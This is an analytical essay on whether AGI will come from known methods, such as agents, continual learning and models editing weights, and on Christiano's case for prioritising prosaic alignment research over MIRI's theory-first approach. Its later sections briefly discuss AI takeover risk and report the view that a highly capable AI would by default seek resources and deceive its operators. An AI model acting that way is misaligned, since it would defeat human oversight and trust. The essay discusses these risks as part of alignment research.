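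In one test, a model learned to translate a series of languages it had never seen. With standard fine-tuning, it forgot earlier languages as it learned later ones, while the model with sleep forgot almost nothing. This is the most relevant of the published results because it measures whether knowledge accumulates. The test is still very different from learning on the job, because the model is told what to learn and given the material, whereas an employee has to notice which of the day's events are worth remembering.

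Other researchers have let models edit weights directly. In November, a group at MIT reported that Astra had changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* explains that the edit repaired a known bug, in a model thousands of times smaller than Astra. Two weeks later, a group led from the University of Illinois had a model with 27 billion weights edit itself. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but several sessions produced no edit. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate as they would need to in continual learning.

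These methods all combine familiar techniques, and the published tests are small or narrow. No test shows a model getting steadily better at an ordinary job over six months. Still, the methods make it harder to argue that researchers have no idea how to begin.

### The verdict on each test

The table grades agents and an imaginary system that learns a job as well as a person does, both from the standpoint of November 2016. The imaginary system is assumed to work roughly like Google's proposal, taking notes during the day and updating its weights at night.

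| Test | Agents | A working continual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Mostly old. Christiano listed short-term and long-term memory, though he didn't suggest ordinary text as the medium. | Mostly old as a goal, since long-term memory was on the list. The method that works would be partly new. |
| Runnable code | Old. An engineer could have written the loop, but had no model worth putting in it. | Partly new. She could have written nightly retraining, with little reason to expect that it would avoid forgetting. |
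| Alignment | Mostly old. Harmful side effects and actions that nobody can fully supervise were already on the 2016 list of problems. | Old in 2016, but new to anyone who planned around the fixed models of 2025. |
| Explanation | Old. Saving one's work is useful, but that isn't a discovery about minds. | Anything from old to very new, depending on whether anyone understands why it works. |
| Ancestry | Very small step. An agent can have exactly the same weights as a chatbot. | Small step. It would share the transformer, pretraining and RL with current systems. |

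Agents therefore count as prosaic on every test. It is less obvious whether continual learning is prosaic for alignment. In 2016, safety researchers usually imagined an RL agent that kept learning as it acted, and Amodei and colleagues listed preventing dangerous experiments by such an agent as one of five problems. Companies later began to release models with fixed weights, which developers could test before release with some confidence that the same weights would still be running a month later. Shah and colleagues postponed work on goal drift partly for that reason. A working continual learner would bring the older problem back, and its safety test results would start to go out of date as soon as it began learning after release.

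The imaginary system gets these grades only because of how it works. Suppose every variation on notes, long contexts and nightly retraining fails, and the first AI to hold down a job depends on a deep new theory of memory. That AI would score as very new on explanation and on runnable code.

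## The case that an insight is still missing

Nobody has shown that notes, long contexts and nightly retraining will fail. Several prominent researchers still expect existing methods to fall short of AGI, but they disagree about what is missing. LeCun thinks it is a model of the physical world, Marcus thinks it is symbols, and Byrnes thinks it is a learning algorithm that so far only brains have. Counting the sceptics can obscure this disagreement, because each may reject the others' remedies.

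### A model of the physical world

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build an alternative to language models. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). He wants systems that use video and other sensor data to learn how the world behaves. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that a system that can predict the state of the world after an action can use those predictions to plan.

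In outline, an encoder turns what the system sees into a compact description $s$. A predictor $f$ estimates how the description will change after an action $a$. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions inside the predictor and picks the one whose end state has the lowest cost $C$:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = f(\hat s_t, a_t), \qquad a^*_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} C(\hat s_{T+1}).$$

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee across a room and is penalized if the cup ends up on the floor. The predictor needs to forecast the cup and the edge of the table but not how the curtains will flutter, so a good encoder leaves the curtains out. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* describes this as AMI's way of dealing with unpredictable sensor data.

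LeCun backs this up with a sum, which 杨 reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \text{ MB} \approx 115 \text{ TB}.$$

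He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But the two totals are nearly equal, so the comparison doesn't show that language models are short of data. Bytes are also a poor measure of what a child learns, since one second of vision is much like the next, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason. Many leading models also already train on images and sound.

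LeCun's practical evidence is better. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that no robot can do a task without training for it and that nobody has built a level 5 car, one that can drive anywhere in any conditions. A teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, and LeCun's point is more or less that this depends on years of earlier practice at seeing and moving. He would be wrong if a language model with cameras and motors, and no separate world model, could do unfamiliar housework about as well as an ordinary adult. This evidence matters little to anyone who uses DeepMind's threshold for AGI, which covers only non-physical tasks.

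According to Observer, LeCun told the VivaTech conference in June 2026 that he hoped for "a complete change of the blueprints of intelligent systems". Under Christiano's wording, LeCun's design would be a smaller change than that, because Christiano's 2016 list of ingredients included model-based RL, which works in much the same way. An AGI built to LeCun's design could therefore still be prosaic.

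### Symbols and rules

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks don't reliably learn rules that contain variables, such as "the output is always the same as the input". In one demonstration he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When then given 1111, the network tended to answer 1110, while people who see the same examples will answer 1111.

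The reason lies in gradient descent. The change to a weight is proportional to the input $x$ that passes through it, multiplied by an error signal $\delta$:

$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \delta \, x.$$

The last digit was always 0 in the training examples, so the weights leading from it never changed, and the network didn't learn what to do with a 1 there. A modern language model copies 1111 easily, but its training data included many odd numbers. Marcus thinks a mind shouldn't need those examples, and he wants engineers to combine networks with explicit symbols and rules.

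*The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) applied a similar argument to reasoning models. Marcus wrote that companies were all demonstrating them on mathematics and code, where computers can generate large amounts of verified data, and that the method was unlikely to work well in the open-ended real world. He would be wrong if a network with no engineered symbols became as dependable on open-ended work as it is on code.

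Agents have made Marcus's position harder to test. When Astra wrote its own route-finding program during a puzzle game, it used symbols and rules that no engineer had put there. Marcus could count that as the hybrid he has been asking for, and his opponents as a network that learned to use a tool. Either way, the idea isn't new, because symbolic programs dominated AI for decades before deep learning.

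### An algorithm that only brains have

Byrnes makes the claim that, if true, would most undermine prosaic AGI. He thinks the human cortex has a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models will never have, whatever scaffolds or further training developers add. The cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units and seems to use much the same learning method throughout. People used the cortex to invent farming, computers and rockets, although it evolved for none of these. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what its layers do, but nobody has turned one into a program with comparable abilities.

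He also points out that the design of the brain has to fit in the genome. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. This is good evidence that a compact learning method exists, but much weaker evidence that researchers don't already have one, since the code that trains a language model is far shorter than the genome.

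One objection is that the cortex may build a huge predictive model, roughly as a transformer does, and that people owe their advantages to other parts of the brain. AGI would then be a language model with some extra parts attached, close to what Christiano described in 2016. Another objection is to Byrnes's guess that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level AI. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections. At one byte each they would fill 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a large gaming card, so he has to assume that a computer could manage with far fewer connections.

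Byrnes has at least made a prediction that could be proved wrong. He doubts that language models will ever write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

### Generalisation, and "one or two" breakthroughs

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who does well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks current models resemble the first. He sees 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and believes the field has now returned to research, though with much bigger computers. He estimated that a system that learns like a person is 5 to 20 years away.

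Sutskever expects existing methods to keep improving but still lack something important, so further progress on benchmarks wouldn't refute his view. A better test is whether models need less and less practice for each new kind of task. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against him, at least in small closed worlds. He declined to say what he thinks the missing principle is, so outsiders can't judge whether it is new.

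Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is often listed with the sceptics but holds a milder view. He said in late 2025 that scaling would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it, though he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. It is hard to think of a result that would contradict this view. Even if more breakthroughs are needed, AGI could still be prosaic. The transformer was also a breakthrough, and it doesn't clearly count as a fundamentally new idea by any of the usual tests.

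### What Altman said about a new architecture

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience of students that he would bet there was "another new architecture to find". He expected it to be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", in the version that Dubach gives in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took this as an admission that AGI requires such an architecture.

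Asked at a Stanford hackathon in February 2026 which neglected field of AI might take off as OpenAI once had, Altman said he expected somebody to find a much better architecture, and that models were finally smart enough to help with the search. In the same talk, he predicted that AGI would exist by the time second-year students graduated, or about mid-2028, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). He did not claim that AGI depended on the new architecture.

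### The AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of those who answered the question said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey received 475 responses in total (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475. Only slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI.

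The question's wording matters more than the sample. "Scaling up current approaches" is close to the frozen-methods claim, so a respondent who expected ten years of ordinary engineering to produce AGI could have answered "very unlikely" and still agreed with Christiano. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows the result to language models, which the question didn't mention. The answers are also old, because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models had only just appeared.

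The answers to another question from the survey appear to support Marcus. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It is hard to know what they meant, because the survey had no rule for deciding what percentage of a system is symbolic when, for example, a language model writes a program and runs it.

The panel's own chapters are less pessimistic than the 76% figure. The chapter on embodied AI states that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks for an agent with human-level performance, and it reports no intrinsic obstacle so far.

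### Which "cannot" claims held up

Some claims about what language models can't do have proved wrong. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes that down. By 2023, language models could correctly answer what happens to the object.

In 2023 LeCun gave talks with a more general argument. If each token has a chance $e$ of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

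$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n.$$

At an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Yet agents often succeed at tasks in which they write far more than 10,000 tokens. The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on the false assumption that mistakes are final. Reasoning models go back and correct themselves, and an agent that breaks a program sees the error message.

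Other claims have lasted better:

| What language models supposedly couldn't do | Source | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn basic physical facts from text | LeCun, 2022 | Overtaken |
| Stay correct over long outputs | LeCun, 2023 | Overtaken |
| Learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | ARC Prize's expectation for ARC-AGI-3 | Overtaken, in closed worlds |
| Do well where a computer can't check the answer | Marcus, 2025 | Partly stands. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful. |
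| Work reliably | Marcus, 2025 | Partly stands. OpenAI's agents still fail at just over half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. |
| Get steadily better at a job over months | Patel and Byrnes | Stands, though few tests have tried it |
| Do untrained physical tasks, or drive anywhere | LeCun, 2026 | Stands |

The sceptics have also changed what they say, to different degrees. LeCun's list of missing parts has stayed much the same. In a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for world models learned from sensory input, consistent memory, planning and reasoning, and AMI gave nearly the same list when it raised money a year later. But he used to illustrate failures with sentences about tables, and now he uses robots and cars. He also grants now that language models are good at code and mathematics. That change is reasonable for someone mainly concerned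 with the physical world, but it fits less well with keeping "reasoning" on the list.

Marcus has narrowed his claim. His 2022 article was called "Deep learning is hitting a wall", though its central argument was about scaling. By 2025 he was saying that *pure* scaling had failed. Companies had by then added reinforcement learning and longer thinking, so the newer claim can be true even if deep learning never hit a wall. LeCun was among those who ridiculed the 2022 article, replying that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Four years later, he cited the shortcomings of self-driving cars to argue that the field needed a new approach.

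Repeated failures of claims about what AI cannot do are a good reason to distrust the next such claim, but they don't prove that known methods are enough. People who collect failed predictions tend to leave out the ones that came true. Sceptics could also be wrong about nine abilities and right about a tenth, and AGI might need all ten.

### How proponents have moved

In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote "The Game is Over!" and said the remaining work was to make the models bigger, safer and more efficient. Much of the progress since has come from other changes, including reinforcement learning on checkable problems, letting models reason longer before answering, and better scaffolds. Proponents now tend to call all of this scaling too. They can always do so after the fact, because almost any method that works improves with more compute.

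We can test proponents of scaling as we tested the sceptics, by asking whether they would have counted the new method as scaling before it succeeded. Amodei does fairly well, because by his account the document he wrote in 2017 already included reaching a goal in RL among the objectives that could scale. People who said in 2022 that only size mattered do badly on this test.

Altman's position has been less clear. According to Marcus, Altman claimed in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as people usually understand it. That December, The Independent reported his prediction that the next big breakthrough would come when AI had "infinite, perfect memory". Two months later he made his bet on a new architecture. These statements are consistent if both advances would improve AI but aren't needed for AGI. However, an outsider can't tell which of them, if either, he counted as something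 OpenAI already knew how to do.

The proponents' dates also have a mixed record. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that an AI smarter than any one person would probably arrive around the end of 2025, and by most people's standards it didn't. Amodei said AGI "could come as early as 2026" (Fortune, 2025), a prediction that the word "could" makes nearly impossible to refute. Altman did better in June 2025, when he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" (Fortune, 2025). Although an insight into a theorem is very different from an insight into intelligence, he was right if OpenAI's claims about open mathematical problems hold up.

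### Whether somebody would already have found it

A method far better than the language model would be worth an enormous amount of money, and thousands of capable people are looking for one, so perhaps none exists. Byrnes, who associates this kind of argument with Christiano, accepts that very profitable technologies rarely appear long after someone could first have invented them.

Byrnes replies that simple ideas can go undiscovered for years. People had wheels and suitcases for a long time before they put them together. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize and the certainty of lasting fame, though the proof may turn out to be short. Researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Byrnes's main argument is that the cortex learns in ways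 that no program does, so at least one good method remains undiscovered.

The examples show that a delay is possible, which is all Byrnes needs to answer anyone who denies it. But most of them are weak comparisons. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year trying to build better systems, far more than luggage makers spent trying to build a better suitcase. The Riemann hypothesis is a closer comparison, but mathematicians can't sell a partial proof, whereas a crude version of a better learning method ought to beat existing systems at something and attract money before anyone has perfected it.

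The history of deep learning weakens that last point. Researchers had multilayer networks for decades before they had enough data and compute to show how good they were, and for much of that time other methods looked better. A successor to deep learning could be in the same position now. By one rough estimate, much lower than the one Cotra used, a human brain performs about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime. A training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025. Small teams have only recently been able to afford many experiments on this scale, so it isn't very surprising that nobody has found a method that needs them.

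### How long a missing insight would take

In his May 2026 post, Alexander granted for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asked how much time that would buy. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If the last breakthrough of a given size came $t$ years ago, the chance of waiting more than another $s$ years is

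$$P(\text{wait} > s) = \frac{t}{t + s}.$$

To derive this, suppose the whole gap between two breakthroughs is $T$ years and the present is a random moment within it. The fraction that has already passed, $t/T$, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The remaining wait is longer than $s$ years when $T$ is greater than $t + s$, which is the same as $t/T$ being less than $t/(t+s)$. The probability of this is $t/(t+s)$.

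The chance is one half when $s = t$ and three quarters when $s = t/3$. Astral Codex Ten gives the first two columns of results for the transformer and deep learning, and the rest follow from the same formula:

| Size of the next breakthrough | $t$ | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
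| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs another revolution like deep learning should give one about a 25% chance of happening within five years. That is roughly how long people who expect language models to lead to AGI think it will take. He is right that this rules out complacency, but he compares the early end of one forecast with the middle of another. At the median, a missing paradigm delays AGI by 9 to 16 years from 2026, which is a lot of extra time for many purposes.

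The formula also relies on a single past interval, which can be a poor guide, as Alexander's own list of landmarks shows. Multilayer networks date from 1967 and modern deep learning from 2010, 43 years later. In 1970, with $t = 3$, the rule would have given even odds of a successor by 1973. In 2009, a year before the breakthrough, with $t = 42$, it would have given even odds of one by 2051. The rule allows for surprises of this size, but it would not have been much use in either year.

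A bigger problem is that Alexander calculates the time until any new paradigm arrives, while the sceptics are waiting for one that supplies what AGI lacks. If a breakthrough as large as the transformer has a one-in-three chance of doing that, the 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years becomes about an 8% chance of the right one. LeCun and Marcus also want different breakthroughs, so they can't both assume that the next one will be the one they want.

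Growth in research pushes the other way. If insights depend on the amount of research and not on the calendar, $t$ and $s$ should be measured in researcher-years. Suppose the research effort has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and continues to do so. The median wait $s$ is then the solution of

$$1.2^{\,s} - 1 = 1 - 1.2^{-9},$$

which is about 3.2 years instead of 9. The 25th percentile falls from 3 years to 1.3. This is probably too optimistic, because easy ideas run out. Alexander says that in most fields the two effects roughly cancel, so that advances arrive at a steady rate, but he expects AI to go faster because the number of researchers has grown so quickly. Many of the new researchers work on language models, though. LeCun complains of a "monoculture", and if he is right, the effort that goes into alternatives has grown much less than the field as a whole.

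Alexander also considers the delay between inventing a paradigm and using it. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went into building up compute that companies now have. If language models stalled, he expects companies would spend a few confused months trying alternatives they already had, then resume scaling. This would require one of those alternatives to be good enough. Byrnes doesn't think anyone has the right one, and he would expect those months to produce nothing. A new method might also run badly on chips that suit transformers, or need data that no company has collected, such as years of recordings from robots.

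### If AI systems find it themselves

The missing idea could come from an AI. Altman said he would use AI to help look for his new architecture. Byrnes expects language models to help the search only in the way that programming libraries and search engines already do. The evidence from 2026 falls somewhere between these two views.

AI systems can improve a well-defined piece of a training process. Dubach reports that AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs, found a 23% speed-up in part of Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That is useful but tiny compared with the gain from a new paradigm. It would take about 230 independent savings of 1% to make training ten times cheaper, a gain in the same range as the estimates for the transformer. METR looked for a clear acceleration in algorithm optimisation and had found none by August, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most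 of the company's longer research tasks.

Current AI systems do worst at deciding what is worth trying. METR saw this when it asked models to design new evaluations. According to 杨, the DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy has argued that language models cannot make the creative leaps of human genius, and that AI may need to experiment in simulated worlds before it can.

This might matter less than it seems, because new learning methods can partly be checked by experiment. A company can have agents propose 10,000 designs, train a small model with each and keep the best, which takes no great insight. But small tests can miss the most important ideas. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so a search that ranked designs by small tests might have missed the transformer. For continual learning there isn't even a quick test, since checking whether a system keeps improving at a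 job for six months takes six months. So AI systems will probably find better versions of existing methods well before they find a theory of memory, if they ever do.

If they did find the missing idea, Christiano's definition would give an awkward result. An AI built entirely from known methods, good at machine-learning research but not yet an AGI, might discover the brain's learning algorithm, which people then use to build the first AGI. That AGI would involve a fundamentally new idea about intelligence, so it wouldn't be prosaic. But the people who said known methods would lead to AGI would have been right in the sense most of them cared about, because developers only had to keep working on those methods. If the AI that made the discovery was already an AGI by the standard in use, the first AGI was prosaic and the insight came afterwards, which is how Altman seems to imagine it.

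In a stranger case, the AI builds its discovery into a successor and nobody recognises the discovery. The successor might count as prosaic under Christiano's description of people building AGI without discovering new ideas, since no person had discovered anything, but it would not under his other wording, which asks whether the system involves a new idea. A forecaster can avoid this problem by asking whether known methods can produce a system that can find whatever those methods lack. Such a system wouldn't need to drive a car, edit Patel's videos or meet most definitions of AGI.

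## Why start safety research with the prosaic case?

A forecaster can wait to see whether known methods are enough for AGI, but a safety researcher has to choose a problem before anyone knows. Christiano argued in 2016 that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, even though he claimed only that its chance was above 10%. His argument has four premises:

1. Researchers can work on aligning prosaic AGI now almost as well as they could with one in front of them.
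2. Building it wouldn't teach people how to align it, and the risk of disaster would be too high if nobody had learned by then.
3. Prosaic AGI is likelier if AGI comes soon, and an hour of alignment work is worth more in that case.
4. Much of the work would still help if AGI turned out not to be prosaic.

He also had to answer the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where some researchers thought that nobody could align such a system.

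### Starting before the details are known

Christiano thought that alignment proposals depended only weakly on details such as the architecture. Even if they depended completely on one such detail, his bound limits how much researchers would gain by knowing it in advance. The bound assumes that researchers without this knowledge bet on the most likely option. If five designs have chances of 25%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 15%, knowing the right one in advance would speed up the work by at most a factor of $1/0.25 = 4$ on average.

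A reader of the essay objected that a whole field wouldn't bet on one design. If it divides its effort in proportion to the chances, only 15% goes to the least likely design, and knowing in advance that this one will succeed would help by a factor of $1/0.15 \approx 6.7$. On average, the share of effort that goes to the right design is

$$0.25^2 + 3 \times 0.20^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.205,$$

which makes the speed-up about 4.9. Christiano replied that his bound was for the first unit of effort, which should go to the likeliest option. The objection changes the number but does little harm to the premise. Even a field that wastes four-fifths of its effort gets the equivalent of two well-aimed years out of ten.

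RLHF is good evidence for the premise, because it moved from video games and simulated robots to chatbots with its central idea intact. But researchers could already test that idea in 2017. Christiano admitted that the more ambitious proposals weren't "shovel-ready", since nobody knew what code to write or even which experiments to run. Some still aren't ready. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, calls its current plan a "hoped-for pipeline". The plan is to detect structure as a model acquires it in training, use it to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure, and train the model to lower that estimate.

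### Arriving without an answer

Developers might respond to an unsolved alignment problem by restricting what powerful systems can do. Christiano worried that anyone who skimped on the restrictions would gain an economic advantage, and that a few defectors could overtake the careful majority. He thought people would probably manage, but he wasn't willing to accept a significant risk of permanent harm. He was less concerned that alignment might turn out to be easy and the early work unnecessary, because researchers should then be able to find a solution quickly and move on.

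A fairly modest risk is enough for this reasoning. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that the odds were perhaps two to one that a non-trivial alignment problem existed at all. Starting from his guess that failed alignment makes the future 10% worse in expectation, he supposed that thorough preparation could halve the loss, and that one extra person could contribute a thousandth of that improvement:

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}.$$

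One twenty-thousandth of the future's total value is a lot for one career, though he said he had made up the numbers.

This premise has probably weakened since 2016, when Christiano was imagining powerful RL on an easily calculated reward. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that the current paradigm might be unusually safe, because models learn a great deal about human values from human text before developers train them to act. A system trained only to win at StarCraft would lack that knowledge. But a model can learn about human values without adopting them, and developers have brought calculated rewards back into training with reasoning models.

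### Why a nearer date counts for more

If AGI arrives soon, it is more likely to be prosaic, because there is less time for anyone to find a new method. Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps 10 times as important if AGI comes within 15 years as if it comes later. His reason was diminishing returns, since more people will have worked on the problem by a later date.

In a simple model, the benefit of research grows with the logarithm of the total effort $E$. The value of an extra hour is then proportional to $1/E$, so Christiano's factor of 10 requires the total by the time of AGI to be 10 times smaller. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which has supplied many of the field's people and much of its money, has grown by 10–25% a year. A tenfold increase takes about 10 years at 25% and about 24 years at 10%. The factor of 10 is therefore reasonable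 for comparing AGI in 2030 with AGI in 2050, but at these rates the difference between 2030 and 2035 is at most about threefold.

Forethought also considers how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, which Christiano left out. Its two authors separately estimated that this value would be 29% and 54% higher if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027, largely because sudden progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On those figures, a researcher should focus on the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the risk of takeover by that much more than in the 2035 scenario. They think people who can start direct work immediately may well meet this condition, while funders should aim closer to 2035. They also warn that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on a different day.

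Toby Ord's *broad timelines* argues that people should plan for a wide range of AGI arrival dates, which leaves room for slow projects such as founding organisations and basic research. A commenter who gives even odds of fully automated AI research within five years replied that most people should still concentrate on the early dates. He argued that it is easier to aim at a world in which less has changed, and that such work transfers well if AGI takes longer. This is very close to Christiano's reasoning, except that "soon" now means a few years instead of 15.

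### What carries over

Christiano expected any AGI to use many of the same techniques as a prosaic one, and so to share some of its alignment problems. By 2019 he was more guarded, telling AI Impacts that his approach might be "totally useless" if AGI didn't come from the kind of learning he was studying, though it would probably still share subproblems with whatever approach researchers needed instead. He thought even expert systems, with rules written by programmers, would involve much of the same reasoning.

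Much of the safety research on current systems would probably still apply under most proposals for a missing insight. LeCun's world models are trained networks, and Marcus wants to add symbols to networks rather than replace them. Research on supervising learned systems would be relevant to both, but research on reading a model's chain of thought might not be, because a different design may not write one.

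### An expected-value example

The premises can be combined into one calculation. The value of an hour spent on a line of research $a$ is

$$V_a = \sum_s P(s)\, w(s)\, t_a(s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the chance of a scenario, $w(s)$ is how much alignment work matters in it, and $t_a(s)$ is how much progress the hour makes on the problem that people would face there. The numbers below are purely illustrative, apart from the weight of 10, which is Christiano's guess.

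| Scenario | Chance | Weight | Chance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosaic AGI within 15 years | 10% | 10 | 1.00 |
| Prosaic AGI later | 8% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Other AGI within 15 years | 10% | 10 | 1.00 |
| Other AGI later | 72% | 1 | 0.72 |

Prosaic AGI has only an 18% chance here. Suppose that an hour of work on it makes 1 unit of progress if AGI is prosaic and 0.2 units if it isn't. An hour spent on a general theory of intelligence makes 0.1 units if AGI is prosaic and 0.4 if it isn't, since nobody knows what the other kind of AGI would look like. Then

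$$V_{\text{prosaic}} = 1.08 + 0.2 \times 1.72 \approx 1.42, \qquad V_{\text{theory}} = 0.1 \times 1.08 + 0.4 \times 1.72 \approx 0.80.$$

With logarithmic returns to each line of research, the best split is in proportion to these values, so prosaic alignment should get about 64% of the effort. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Prosaic | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 0.80 |
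| Nothing carries over from prosaic work to other AGI | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| Prosaic AGI has an 18% chance whether AGI comes early or late | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Work is worth the same whenever AGI comes | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| An hour on prosaic AGI makes only 0.3 units of progress on it | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| An hour on theory makes 0.8 units of progress on other AGI | 1.42 | 1.48 |

Urgency raises the value of both kinds of research, so it favours prosaic work only if an early AGI would probably be prosaic. The conclusion that prosaic work should come first also reverses if prosaic alignment is much harder than Christiano thought or theory is much more productive, which were the points on which MIRI disagreed with him. The chance of prosaic AGI has risen, which strengthens the case for prosaic work. By 2023 Christiano's own estimate must have been well above 10%.

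### Messy systems and understood ones

MIRI wanted the first AGI to rest on a theory of intelligence that its builders understood. *MIRI's Approach* says that extensive testing is essential but not enough, and that before anyone deploys a system smarter than people, its designers should also know how it searches for solutions and why it will find only acceptable ones. The alternative was a "messy" AGI, which developers would find through gradient descent or some other large search without knowing how it worked.

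In 2017 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, set out the intuitions behind Christiano's and MIRI's views. Both agreed that a very intelligent system could have silly goals, that by default it would seek resources and deceive its operators, and that patching individual failures wouldn't fix the underlying problem.

MIRI's main intuition was that people stop being confused about thinking when they find the algorithm behind it. Taylor's example was minimax, a rule for games that picks the move with the best worst-case outcome. It is an idealised version of how a person looks ahead, so a programmer can explain the program's move by following the same reasoning. She can't do this with a neural network that predicts whether mathematical statements are true. The network may predict well, but its designers still don't understand how to reason about unproved mathematics, because they can't read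 the method from the weights. MIRI thought that if designers can't explain why a system does what it does, they have little reason to believe it is aligned.

Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, with few simple rules to discover. AI researchers had often tried to write down idealised rules of thought, and learned rules had often worked better. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and unlikely to invent a more capable kind of AI, so he wanted ways to align whatever methods worked best. He thought careful supervision could be practical because people need to check only a sample of decisions. Someone who spends an eight-hour day judging one decision in every 100,000, at a second each, oversees about 28 hours of the system's work.

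Christiano has so far been right about which systems would come first. Developers produced all of today's leading models through training, and no system built on a theory of intelligence is nearly as capable. That makes MIRI's alternative less practical, but MIRI's complaint still applies because developers can't explain much of what those models do.

The two sides also wanted different things from an aligned AI. Christiano wanted one that could compete with unaligned systems. He told AI Impacts that MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI that did a single task, such as copying a strawberry without causing much other damage. Taylor thought the two programmes might fit together. Theorists could look for an ideal method of reasoning that was far too slow to run, and Christiano's methods could train a practical system to approximate it.

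### Wei Dai's doubts about both sides

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, thought Christiano and MIRI were both too optimistic. He worried, among other things, about whether people could work out what they really value. Philosophers can't settle such questions by experiment, and opinions on them tend to diverge. Christiano's plans would leave people to do this thinking under time pressure while other AI systems tried to manipulate them.

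Dai's other concern was that an aligned AI would be harder to design, maintain and secure than an AI with a simple goal, because it has to represent complicated human values. Christiano replied in the same discussion that the question was how much harder. Both 1,000% more work and 0.1% more seemed plausible to him, and he hoped that the extra work would grow more slowly than the work of building the system.

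They also tried to estimate how much aligned AI would be worth if another danger followed soon after, such as a destructive technology or a philosophical mistake. Let $P_1$ be the chance that the world learns to coordinate before AI becomes dangerous, and $P_2$ the chance that it does so before the next danger. Solving alignment is worth $1 - P_1$ if no other danger follows and $P_2 - P_1$ if one does. With $P_1 = 20\%$ and $P_2 = 60\%$, the next danger cuts the value from 0.8 to 0.4.

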